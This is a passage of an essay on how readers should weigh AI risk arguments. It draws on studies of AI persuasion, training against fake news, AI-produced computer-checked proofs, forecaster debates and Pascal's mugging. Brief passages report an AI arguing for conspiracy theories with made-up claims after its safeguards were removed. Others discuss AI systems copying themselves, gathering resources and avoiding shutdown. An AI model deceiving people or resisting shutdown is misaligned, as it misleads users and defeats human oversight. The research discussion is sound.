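It is hard to know which row describes you. Tests of readers and filters give some figures, but people are poor at working this out from experience unless someone tells them when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured whether it could change people's minds in the fifth.

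When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference. They also found only limited evidence that true claims are easier to argue for, since these had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their own answer.

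The researchers chose questions that people find hard (in a trial run, people got 47% right with two options), so the results don't show that everyone is helpless on every subject. But AI risk is a hard question too, and nobody gets prompt feedback about it. A reader can get some feedback by writing down what she expects AI systems to be able to do in a year and checking later. That would test her judgement of one part of the argument, but not of what such systems would do if people lost control of them.

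### How selection for persuasiveness changes the odds

The reader in the third row may also become a worse judge, even if she is just as careful, when the arguments she meets change. People share arguments that convinced them, and authors revise their arguments until test readers stop objecting. Revision makes sound arguments clearer, but it also makes unsound ones harder to fault, because the author removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest.

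If revising the unsound arguments raises the share that fool her from 2% to 30%, only 3% of the arguments that convince her are sound, instead of 31%. Revising the sound arguments as well would help little, because the figure would still be about 3% even if all 10 of them convinced her.

Selection can also lead her to count the same evidence twice. Suppose she sees only arguments that have already convinced a friend who judges exactly as she does. Of the original 1,000, 29 convince the friend, and all 29 then convince her. About 31% of these are sound, as before, so her own agreement adds no evidence to her friend's. Similarly, when an argument has convinced a whole community of like-minded readers, their agreement may be no more evidence than one reader's.

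Recent experiments show that AI can be persuasive without being accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI system argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant.

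People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), although the fact-check found a larger share of the claims for the theories to be false (26.5%, compared with 11.8%). This may be partly because everyone had picked a theory they already found somewhat plausible. For these people, finding an argument persuasive was almost no guide to which side was right.

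Some of the results were more encouraging. Arguments against the theories, the side that was usually right, moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for them moved only 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them.

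The arguments seem to have persuaded people because they offered evidence, or what looked like evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of these conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in the theories by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version did. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The effect was much weaker only when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This suggests that people respond to reasons more than to tricks, which is encouraging, but the people Costello's team studied also responded to invented reasons.

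The number of claims also affects how persuasive an argument is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the conditions it compared. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to about 12, it was no more persuasive than the human experts. They could not tell whether each claim added a little to the effect, whether a larger number made it more likely that one would persuade someone, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case.

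*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimated that an AI built to be as persuasive as possible would shift political opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average version tested. It warned that such systems may give people a lot of inaccurate information. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since conversations with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They may just be a by-product of making so many claims. Either way, listeners cannot tell whether the claims are true from how many there are.

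The experiments used short conversations about politics and conspiracy theories, and most people who read a book about AI risk have more time to check its claims. They are still a reason to distrust the feeling of being overwhelmed by evidence, whether the author is warning about AI or ridiculing the warnings. It is better to look up the few claims that the conclusion depends on. A reader can also check whether the author presents the strongest objections. Fantl points out that doing so gives readers some of the background they need to judge the argument, so their agreement means more. However, authors choose which objections to present, so it is safer to read a critic as well.

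### People who have to trust their own reasoning

Someone whose job is to solve a problem cannot treat every convincing thought about it as worthless. A researcher trying to make AI systems safe may have to follow an idea for months, and she would never finish if she stopped at each step to remind herself that clever people disagree and that most such ideas fail. And if everyone in a field deferred to everyone else, nobody would find the mistakes they all shared.

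This is a good objection to helplessness as a general habit, but it doesn't show that her conclusions are likely to be true. She can work out what follows from an idea without believing it, as mathematicians do when they assume something to refute it. When she acts on her reasoning, or tells other people how worried they should be, she needs to ask how reliable it is.

A researcher may still have earned more confidence than an outsider would guess. If her detailed account of how a system works has repeatedly predicted what the system does, she has had the feedback that people in the experiments lacked. Disagreement from someone who has not examined the same details need not lower her confidence much. But her confidence is justified only on the kinds of question where her judgment has been tested. She may be an excellent judge of why a training run failed and have no track record on whether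 AI will end civilisation. This applies both to researchers who expect it to and to those who are sure it won't.

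## What happened when filters and close reading were tested

People who reject arguments by genre assume that doing so removes far more bad arguments than good ones, and those who tell them to read first assume that reading would improve their judgement. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions. The largest set of experiments is on fake news, and in these psychologists trained people to recognise deception by its surface signs.

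### Training people to recognise fake news

Psychologists call this training inoculation, because it gives people a weak dose of manipulation in the hope that they will resist stronger doses later. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that people have played more than a million times. The player pretends to be a fake-news publisher and wins followers with six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. In the early experiments, people rated the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7, played for about 15 minutes, and rated headlines again. They rated the fake headlines as less reliable the second time, and the researchers concluded that the game helped people spot misinformation.

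Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, pointed out that someone who had become suspicious of everything would also trust fake headlines less. The experiments had included some true headlines, but the researchers left the ratings of these out of their main analysis in one case and did not report them in another.

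To find out what had happened, the two psychologists used signal detection theory. In this theory, a reader accepts a headline if it seems true enough to pass her acceptance threshold. Her discrimination depends on how much truer true headlines seem to her than false ones, and moving the threshold does not change that difference.

Suppose that true headlines score one point higher on average than false ones on some scale of apparent truth, and that both sets of scores have a standard deviation of one point. In this table, the low threshold is the average score of a false headline, and the high threshold is the average score of a true one.

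| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 84% | 50% |
| False headlines accepted | 50% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio for truth when she accepts | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Likelihood ratio for falsehood when she rejects | 3.2 | 1.7 |

With the high threshold, her acceptance of a headline is better evidence that it is true, but her rejection is weaker evidence that it is false. Similarly, we learn little from a critic's rejection of an argument if he rejects nearly all of them.

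Whether a high threshold is worthwhile depends on the base rate. If 90 of 100 headlines are true, raising the threshold rejects about 3 more false ones but also about 31 more true ones. In a genre where only 10 of 1,000 arguments are sound, it rejects about 338 more unsound ones and about 3 more sound ones. Greater suspicion can therefore be sensible, even though it does not improve anyone's ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

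Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published studies. They measured discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of suspicion runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to +1, for someone who calls everything false.

| Group | People | Discrimination before and after | Suspicion before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
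| *Bad News* players, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News* players, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Bad News* players, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| *Bad News* players online, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Players of *Go Viral!*, a similar game, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group for *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

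Every group of players became more suspicious. In the first three rows, the changes in discrimination were too small to distinguish from chance. The large online study found a small improvement, but its true headlines came from major news events that many players would have recognised, and the researchers had made up the false ones. Discrimination also improved among the *Go Viral!* players, but it improved nearly as much in the control group, who had not played the game.

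Comparing average ratings for true and false headlines does not solve the problem either, as Higham has argued. Someone might rate every true headline 5 and every false one 4 before training, then 6 and 3 afterward. The gap triples only because they used more of the scale, since they separated the headlines perfectly both times.

For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated one of the original studies with more true posts. About half of the 353 participants played *Bad News* and the rest played *Tetris*. Among the *Bad News* players, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. They did not get better at telling true posts from false ones. The teams could not tell whether players had raised their threshold for calling a post believable or had come to see all the posts as less believable.

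One earlier experiment, with 1,002 people in India, had found a clear improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, reversed the order of the sets for about half of 150 Indian participants. The improvement fell to 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Their experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, but not a very small one.

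Two analyses of experiments on inoculation against misinformation reached opposite conclusions. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling misinformation from reliable information. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people, including some that used videos instead of games, and found that people got better at telling the two apart and did not become more suspicious.

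The psychologist Stafford says in his newsletter *Helping people spot misinformation* that the second result moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. But he notes that all 33 experiments came from the group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as fakes that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not correct it. The critics' evidence is not fully independent either, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also worked on the Indian experiment. Graham's student teams were independent of both camps, and their result favours the critics.

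So it is still disputed whether inoculation improves discrimination at all, and any effect is probably small. Paying people for correct answers worked better. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, payment improved discrimination without changing the threshold, which suggests that some people could already judge headlines better than they usually bothered to. Feedback may also help a little. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which those who played *Bad News* and then did exercises with feedback improved by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve.

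All these experiments used short headlines or posts, which give a reader much less information than a book does. They still show how a filter can seem to work when it doesn't. People who learn to distrust frightening arguments about AI, or reassuring ones from AI companies, will reject more bad arguments and feel that their judgement has improved. But they can't tell whether it has without knowing how many good arguments they have also started to reject.

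### Claimed proofs of famous problems

Mathematicians have a filter with a better reputation, which they apply to claimed solutions of famous open problems. So many of these are wrong that an expert who checked them all would have no time for anything else. In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a paper that claimed a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. He answered that he hadn't read it and that it somehow hadn't seemed plausible enough to read. Three readers of his blog said it looked good. The paper turned out to contain a mistake, and its author withdrew the claim.

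This led Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, to ask how to decide within ten minutes whether such a paper was worth reading. Some of his signs concern style, such as not using TeX, the standard software for writing mathematics, or dwelling on the deep philosophical implications of the result. He thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he knew of important exceptions, such as the quantum computing pioneers David Deutsch and Lov Grover.

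Other signs require expert knowledge. A paper may contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it, or its argument may prove too much. For example, an author might claim that a problem takes an extremely long time to solve, using reasoning that applies equally well to a similar problem that has a known fast solution. An expert can look for this without following every step of the argument.

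Aaronson's last sign is that the methods seem too weak for the problem. He called this sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs and be unable to prove the driver wrong, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

So this filter is partly a quick form of close reading, and its most useful signs work only for someone who already has good judgment. Aaronson wrote that a paper could fail some of the tests and still be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. He had an advantage over people who filter AI risk arguments, because in mathematics he could usually learn whether he had been right.

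Aaronson's record on the best-known cases is good. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P≠NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Aaronson doubted it, and according to his post on the episode, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), researchers who studied the paper worked out within days why it failed. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reported that in 2017 he offered to bet $200,000 against another such proof, by Norbert Blum. Blum later accepted that his proof was wrong. But these are a few prominent cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many correct papers the filter would have rejected.

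Other people still had to read the papers that Aaronson set aside. He said the researchers who did this for Deolalikar's proof deserved "undying gratitude". A filter like his is safe for one person to use partly because other people don't use it. If every expert had relied on the ten signs, nobody would have found the mistakes in Deolalikar's proof, and a correct proof that looked wrong might have gone unread for years.

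### When a computer can check the proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

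One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate solution is very hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages she sent him after trying to read the paper. She found it "horribly written", with irrelevant citations, and complained that it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

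These are very close to the faults that Aaronson told readers to look for in 2008. In the comments on that post, he added another sign, that a paper never discusses the barriers that stopped earlier attempts. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, and Lean had checked it, but a reader applying his filter would have had good reason to stop reading. Moshkovitz spent the following weeks studying the proof with an AI system and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. According to Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects science blogs, she was lecturing on it by the end of October and had identified a new kind of code as its main innovation.

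More proofs followed in November. One evening somebody asked Aaronson how many more years it would take AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he woke the next morning to news of a proof of a more general version, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P≠NP. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs gave slightly different bounds.

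For decades, someone who heard that a famous math problem had been solved was nearly always right to ignore the news. By 2026, a base rate taken from those years would have been badly misleading, because its cases, though real and numerous, all came from a time when only people wrote proofs. The old rate may still hold for a stranger's paper with no computer-checked proof, but it does not hold for a Lean-checked result from a leading AI company. Anyone who treats both simply as "claimed breakthroughs" will misjudge at least one of them.

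Reliable checking also makes the base rate matter much less. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 claimed proofs is correct, and that a checker passes 99% of the correct ones but only one in a million incorrect ones. A correct proof is then 990,000 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so a proof that passes has a 99.9% chance of being correct. Even a reader who began with extreme doubt should accept it, whatever the paper looks like.

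Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since Lean checks only what it is given. This can be quick. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement for one of OpenAI's results on the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

In 2008 Aaronson had already considered the suggestion that authors write their proofs in a form computers can check. He agreed that this would remove the dilemma, but hardly anyone did it, so he compared the suggestion to telling an injured patient in the emergency room that drivers should wear seat belts. AI has since made writing proofs in this form much easier. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs into checkable form was changing mathematics.

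Proofs are now easy to check, but this has not given anyone more time to read. In a post on Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler complains that there are too few experts to turn the new papers into summaries that other people can use. Mathematicians therefore still need filters to choose which proofs to study, though they have less need for filters to guess which proofs are correct.

No comparable checker exists for AI risk arguments. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises describe the AI systems people will build. Someone has to assess those premises by reading and gathering evidence, so it matters whether reading and discussion change what people think.

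### What happened when forecasters discussed AI risk

Estimates of the risk vary widely, even among researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers varied much less and had a median of 10%. The models were probably trained on much the same texts, including published surveys of experts, so their answers aren't 241 independent opinions.

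The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement. Its 2022 tournament ran from June to October and included 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, and then in mixed teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Months of discussion did little to close the gap between the groups. In the final estimates, published in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

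The specialists may have started with unusually high estimates for people who know about AI, because people are more likely to study threats to humanity if they already think those threats are serious. Superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or so.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

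| Achievement by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. The four results are far from independent, because faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together. The combined ratio is therefore probably nearer to 3 or 4 than to the figure of about 65 we would get by treating the results as independent and multiplying their ratios. The results concern only how fast AI improves, not whether people will keep control of it.

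The institute then had a smaller group discuss AI risk much more closely. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI risk spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading and debating each other's arguments. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were all specialists. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

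### What the two sides disagreed about

The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and change people's minds. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. Many of the sceptics therefore did not think the danger was absurd. They expected powerful AI to arrive later or to change the world more slowly, and they thought that anyone predicting a catastrophe this century had a heavy burden of proof. That last view is close to giving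 an argument a low starting probability because of its genre, but these sceptics held it after weeks of reading the arguments.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in 493 episodes from 2018 to 2026. The models extracted the premises behind each conclusion, including those the guest left unstated. The study then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for the basic disagreements from which the others followed.

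| Type of premise | Share of basic disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what would follow. They seldom disagreed about whether extinction would be bad, and they disagreed less than one might expect about the present state of AI. Koçak and colleagues think the institute's debates support the same conclusion.

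Their example of two guests shows that both sides use arguments from genre. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, which is an appeal to a reference class. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligent AI for good, compared trying to control it to building a perpetual-motion machine. If the comparison is right, we could dismiss every plan for permanent control without reading it. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it contradicts well-tested laws, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether anything similar rules out controlling AI. LeCun's appeal to history has a similar weakness, because people could learn from earlier failures only if they survived them.

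These results are limited because podcast guests are a selected group and may not say aloud what really convinced them. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had recorded 200 of the extracted arguments correctly and had no objection to 196, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements. Still, the results are a reason to ask which premise someone rejects before calling them a doomer or a denialist.

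Some experts may reject the arguments without knowing them well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central step in many AI risk arguments. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off, because those things help with almost any goal. The experts least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

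A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the unconcerned experts would worry more if they read more, because people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the danger. The institute's sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views, which is some evidence that more reading would have little effect. But most of them were forecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently. Unfamiliarity also does not mean indifference, since 78% of Field's experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

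### Why the estimates moved so little

In the eight-week debate, the worried group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, mostly because it started from a much higher probability. This difference makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. If two people both gave an argument a likelihood ratio of 3, the argument would take one from 25% to 50%, but the other from 0.1% to only 0.3%.

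Odds give a fairer comparison. The sceptics' median odds of a catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.2, while the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.3, so the two groups moved about equally. The worried group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' before the debate and about 208 times afterwards. Some individuals may have moved further than the medians show, but the shifts were small even in odds. Different starting points cannot explain that, because a strong argument should multiply everyone's odds by the same large factor.

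The arguments may have been uninformative. If people would make equally convincing cases for and against AI risk whether or not AI was dangerous, Alexander's and Fantl's reasons for not updating would apply. Or the arguments may have been informative but already familiar to participants, most of whom had thought about AI before. Someone who has already taken an argument into account should not update again when they hear it repeated. Strong arguments on opposite sides could also have cancelled each other out.

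The participants may also have been stubborn. People who have given a public estimate may not want to abandon it, and superforecasters and specialists both have reputations to protect. From the final numbers alone, we can't distinguish a stubborn reader from one who has correctly judged that the arguments are worthless. The lack of movement in their estimates therefore shows neither that reading AI risk arguments is a waste of time nor that sceptics refuse to listen.

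Better experiments could separate some of these explanations. The institute's participants said how much certain events would change their estimates, so researchers can check whether the estimates change by that much when the events occur. Participants whose estimates don't are either stubborn or were wrong about what would persuade them. To learn whether the arguments have any effect, researchers could recruit experts who have never heard of instrumental convergence, have a random half read the best case for it and the best reply, and then compare the two halves' estimates. Even a large difference would show only that the reading was persuasive, so researchers would also need forecasts they could later score to learn whether it had improved anyone's judgement.

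## Weighing the cost of a wrong dismissal and choosing a response

The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks finished almost as far apart as they started, so most other people will also have to act before they know who is right. How carefully someone should examine an argument before dismissing it depends partly on how much harm a wrong dismissal would do. It also depends on whether they are dismissing only the argument or its conclusion too, because an argument can fail and still have a true conclusion.

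### What is left when an argument fails

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientists who calculate that a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose a team of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, so its total chance is the sum of the two:

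P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Substituting this in both places gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then just under one in a billion, and the second part is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

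The chance of a serious flaw in the experts' work is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

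Many of these errors would not have changed a conclusion, but some errors do, even when careful people know the stakes are high. In 1954, American bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, and it matters a great deal. Before a particle collider opened near New York, physicists calculated that the risk of its turning the Earth into an exotic kind of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did point out a flaw. The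 Earth's survival was poor evidence of safety, because nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. Finding a flaw in a safety argument therefore does not by itself show that the danger is greater than people thought.

One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. Researchers have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sceptic who wants to dismiss AI risk on the same grounds has to explain why none of them is plausible.

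The formula also applies to someone who rejects an argument that AI is dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would be 50% likely if the argument were sound, but she thinks it has only a 3% chance of being sound. Without the argument, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate is about 2.5%, with 1.5% coming from the argument and 0.97% from everything else. If she then finds a fatal mistake in the argument, her estimate falls to 1%. To lower it further, she would need evidence that AI is safe, because refuting the argument more thoroughly would have no effect.

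Very high estimates should come down for the same reason. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) imagined an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and the election is a coin toss if it is, the incumbent's chance is only 99.5%. Similarly, an argument may imply a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe. If the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it isn't, the overall risk is about 72%.

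The correction is small for moderate estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, as the debaters did, might allow a 1% chance that her reasoning is flawed and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. Her estimate then doubles to 0.2%. The formula most undermines claims that the risk is practically zero or that doom is practically certain.

### When reading is worth the cost

Someone who has settled on a rough probability still has to decide whether to read the next warning. Let p be the share of warnings in its genre that are sound. Reading would convince her of a share h of the sound warnings and a share f of the unsound ones. Heeding a sound warning brings a benefit B, heeding an unsound one does harm C, and reading a warning takes effort k.

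If she ignores the warning, she gains and loses nothing compared with carrying on as before. If she reads it and acts only when it convinces her, she can expect to gain phB from sound warnings, lose (1 − p)fC on unsound ones, and pay k. So reading beats ignoring when:

phB > (1 − p)fC + k

For the reader in the 1,000-argument example, p is 1%, h is 90% and f is 30%. If reading takes her no time or effort, the condition becomes 0.009B > 0.297C, so reading is worthwhile if B is more than 33 times C.

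She could also act on every warning, whatever she thinks of it. She would then benefit from the sound warnings she would have wrongly rejected, which adds p(1 − h)B, or 0.001B. But she would also act on the unsound ones she would have seen through, which subtracts (1 − p)(1 − f)C, or 0.693C. Acting on every warning therefore has the better expected result when B is more than 693 times C.

| Sound warnings in the genre | Sound ones that convince | Unsound ones that convince | Reading beats ignoring if B is above | Acting regardless is best if B is above |
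|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 30% | 99C | 99C |
| 1% | 90% | 30% | 33C | 693C |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.2C | 970C |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 3C | 63C |
| 0.1% | 90% | 30% | 333C | 6,993C |

In the first row, reading never helps, because the reader can't tell sound warnings from unsound ones. She should ignore them all if B is below 99C and heed them all if it is above. In the third row, the reader is a much better judge, and reading is worthwhile once B reaches 2.2C. At these low base rates, cutting the share of unsound warnings that fool her from 30% to 2% lowers the threshold as much as raising the base rate about fifteenfold. Such a large improvement is a lot to hope for, since the experiments on fake news found that training did little or nothing to help people tell real news from fake.

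The burden of reading matters most to good judges. If it is a tenth of the burden of heeding a false warning, the threshold rises from 33C to 44C for the reader in the second row. For the reader in the third row, it rises from 2.2C to 13C, because she is so seldom fooled that her main burden is the time she spends reading.

B depends on both how bad the disaster would be and what the reader can do about it. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but a person whose efforts have a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing it would save one life on average. A minister who can change the law has a much larger B than a member of the public. Someone who would do nothing differently has a B of zero, so curiosity is her only reason to read the argument.

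C can also be large. In the swine flu scare of 1976, American officials paid for about 40 million vaccinations against an epidemic that never came. A government that restricted AI because of a false warning might delay useful medicines. The inequality slightly overstates such losses because it counts every unsound warning as a false alarm, when some have true conclusions and acting on those would help too.

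### Pascal's mugging

The last column of the table has the uncomfortable implication that, if B is large enough, the reader should act on an argument even if it hasn't convinced her. Anyone can make B larger by describing a worse disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky wrote the number in a notation where a few extra symbols make it vastly larger. Those symbols also make the threat somewhat less believable, but by a much smaller factor, so a person who multiplies probabilities by lives seems obliged to pay. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no satisfactory solution.

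*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for 100 livres tomorrow. Pascal refuses, but admits that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep his word. The mugger then raises his offer to 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

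The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal's wallet is worth about one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for it. On average, Pascal would get 100 days in exchange for one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he gives the mugger the wallet.

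Pascal's first answer was better because he lowered the probability as the promise grew. His mistake the second time was to name one probability for promises of every size before hearing the offer. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

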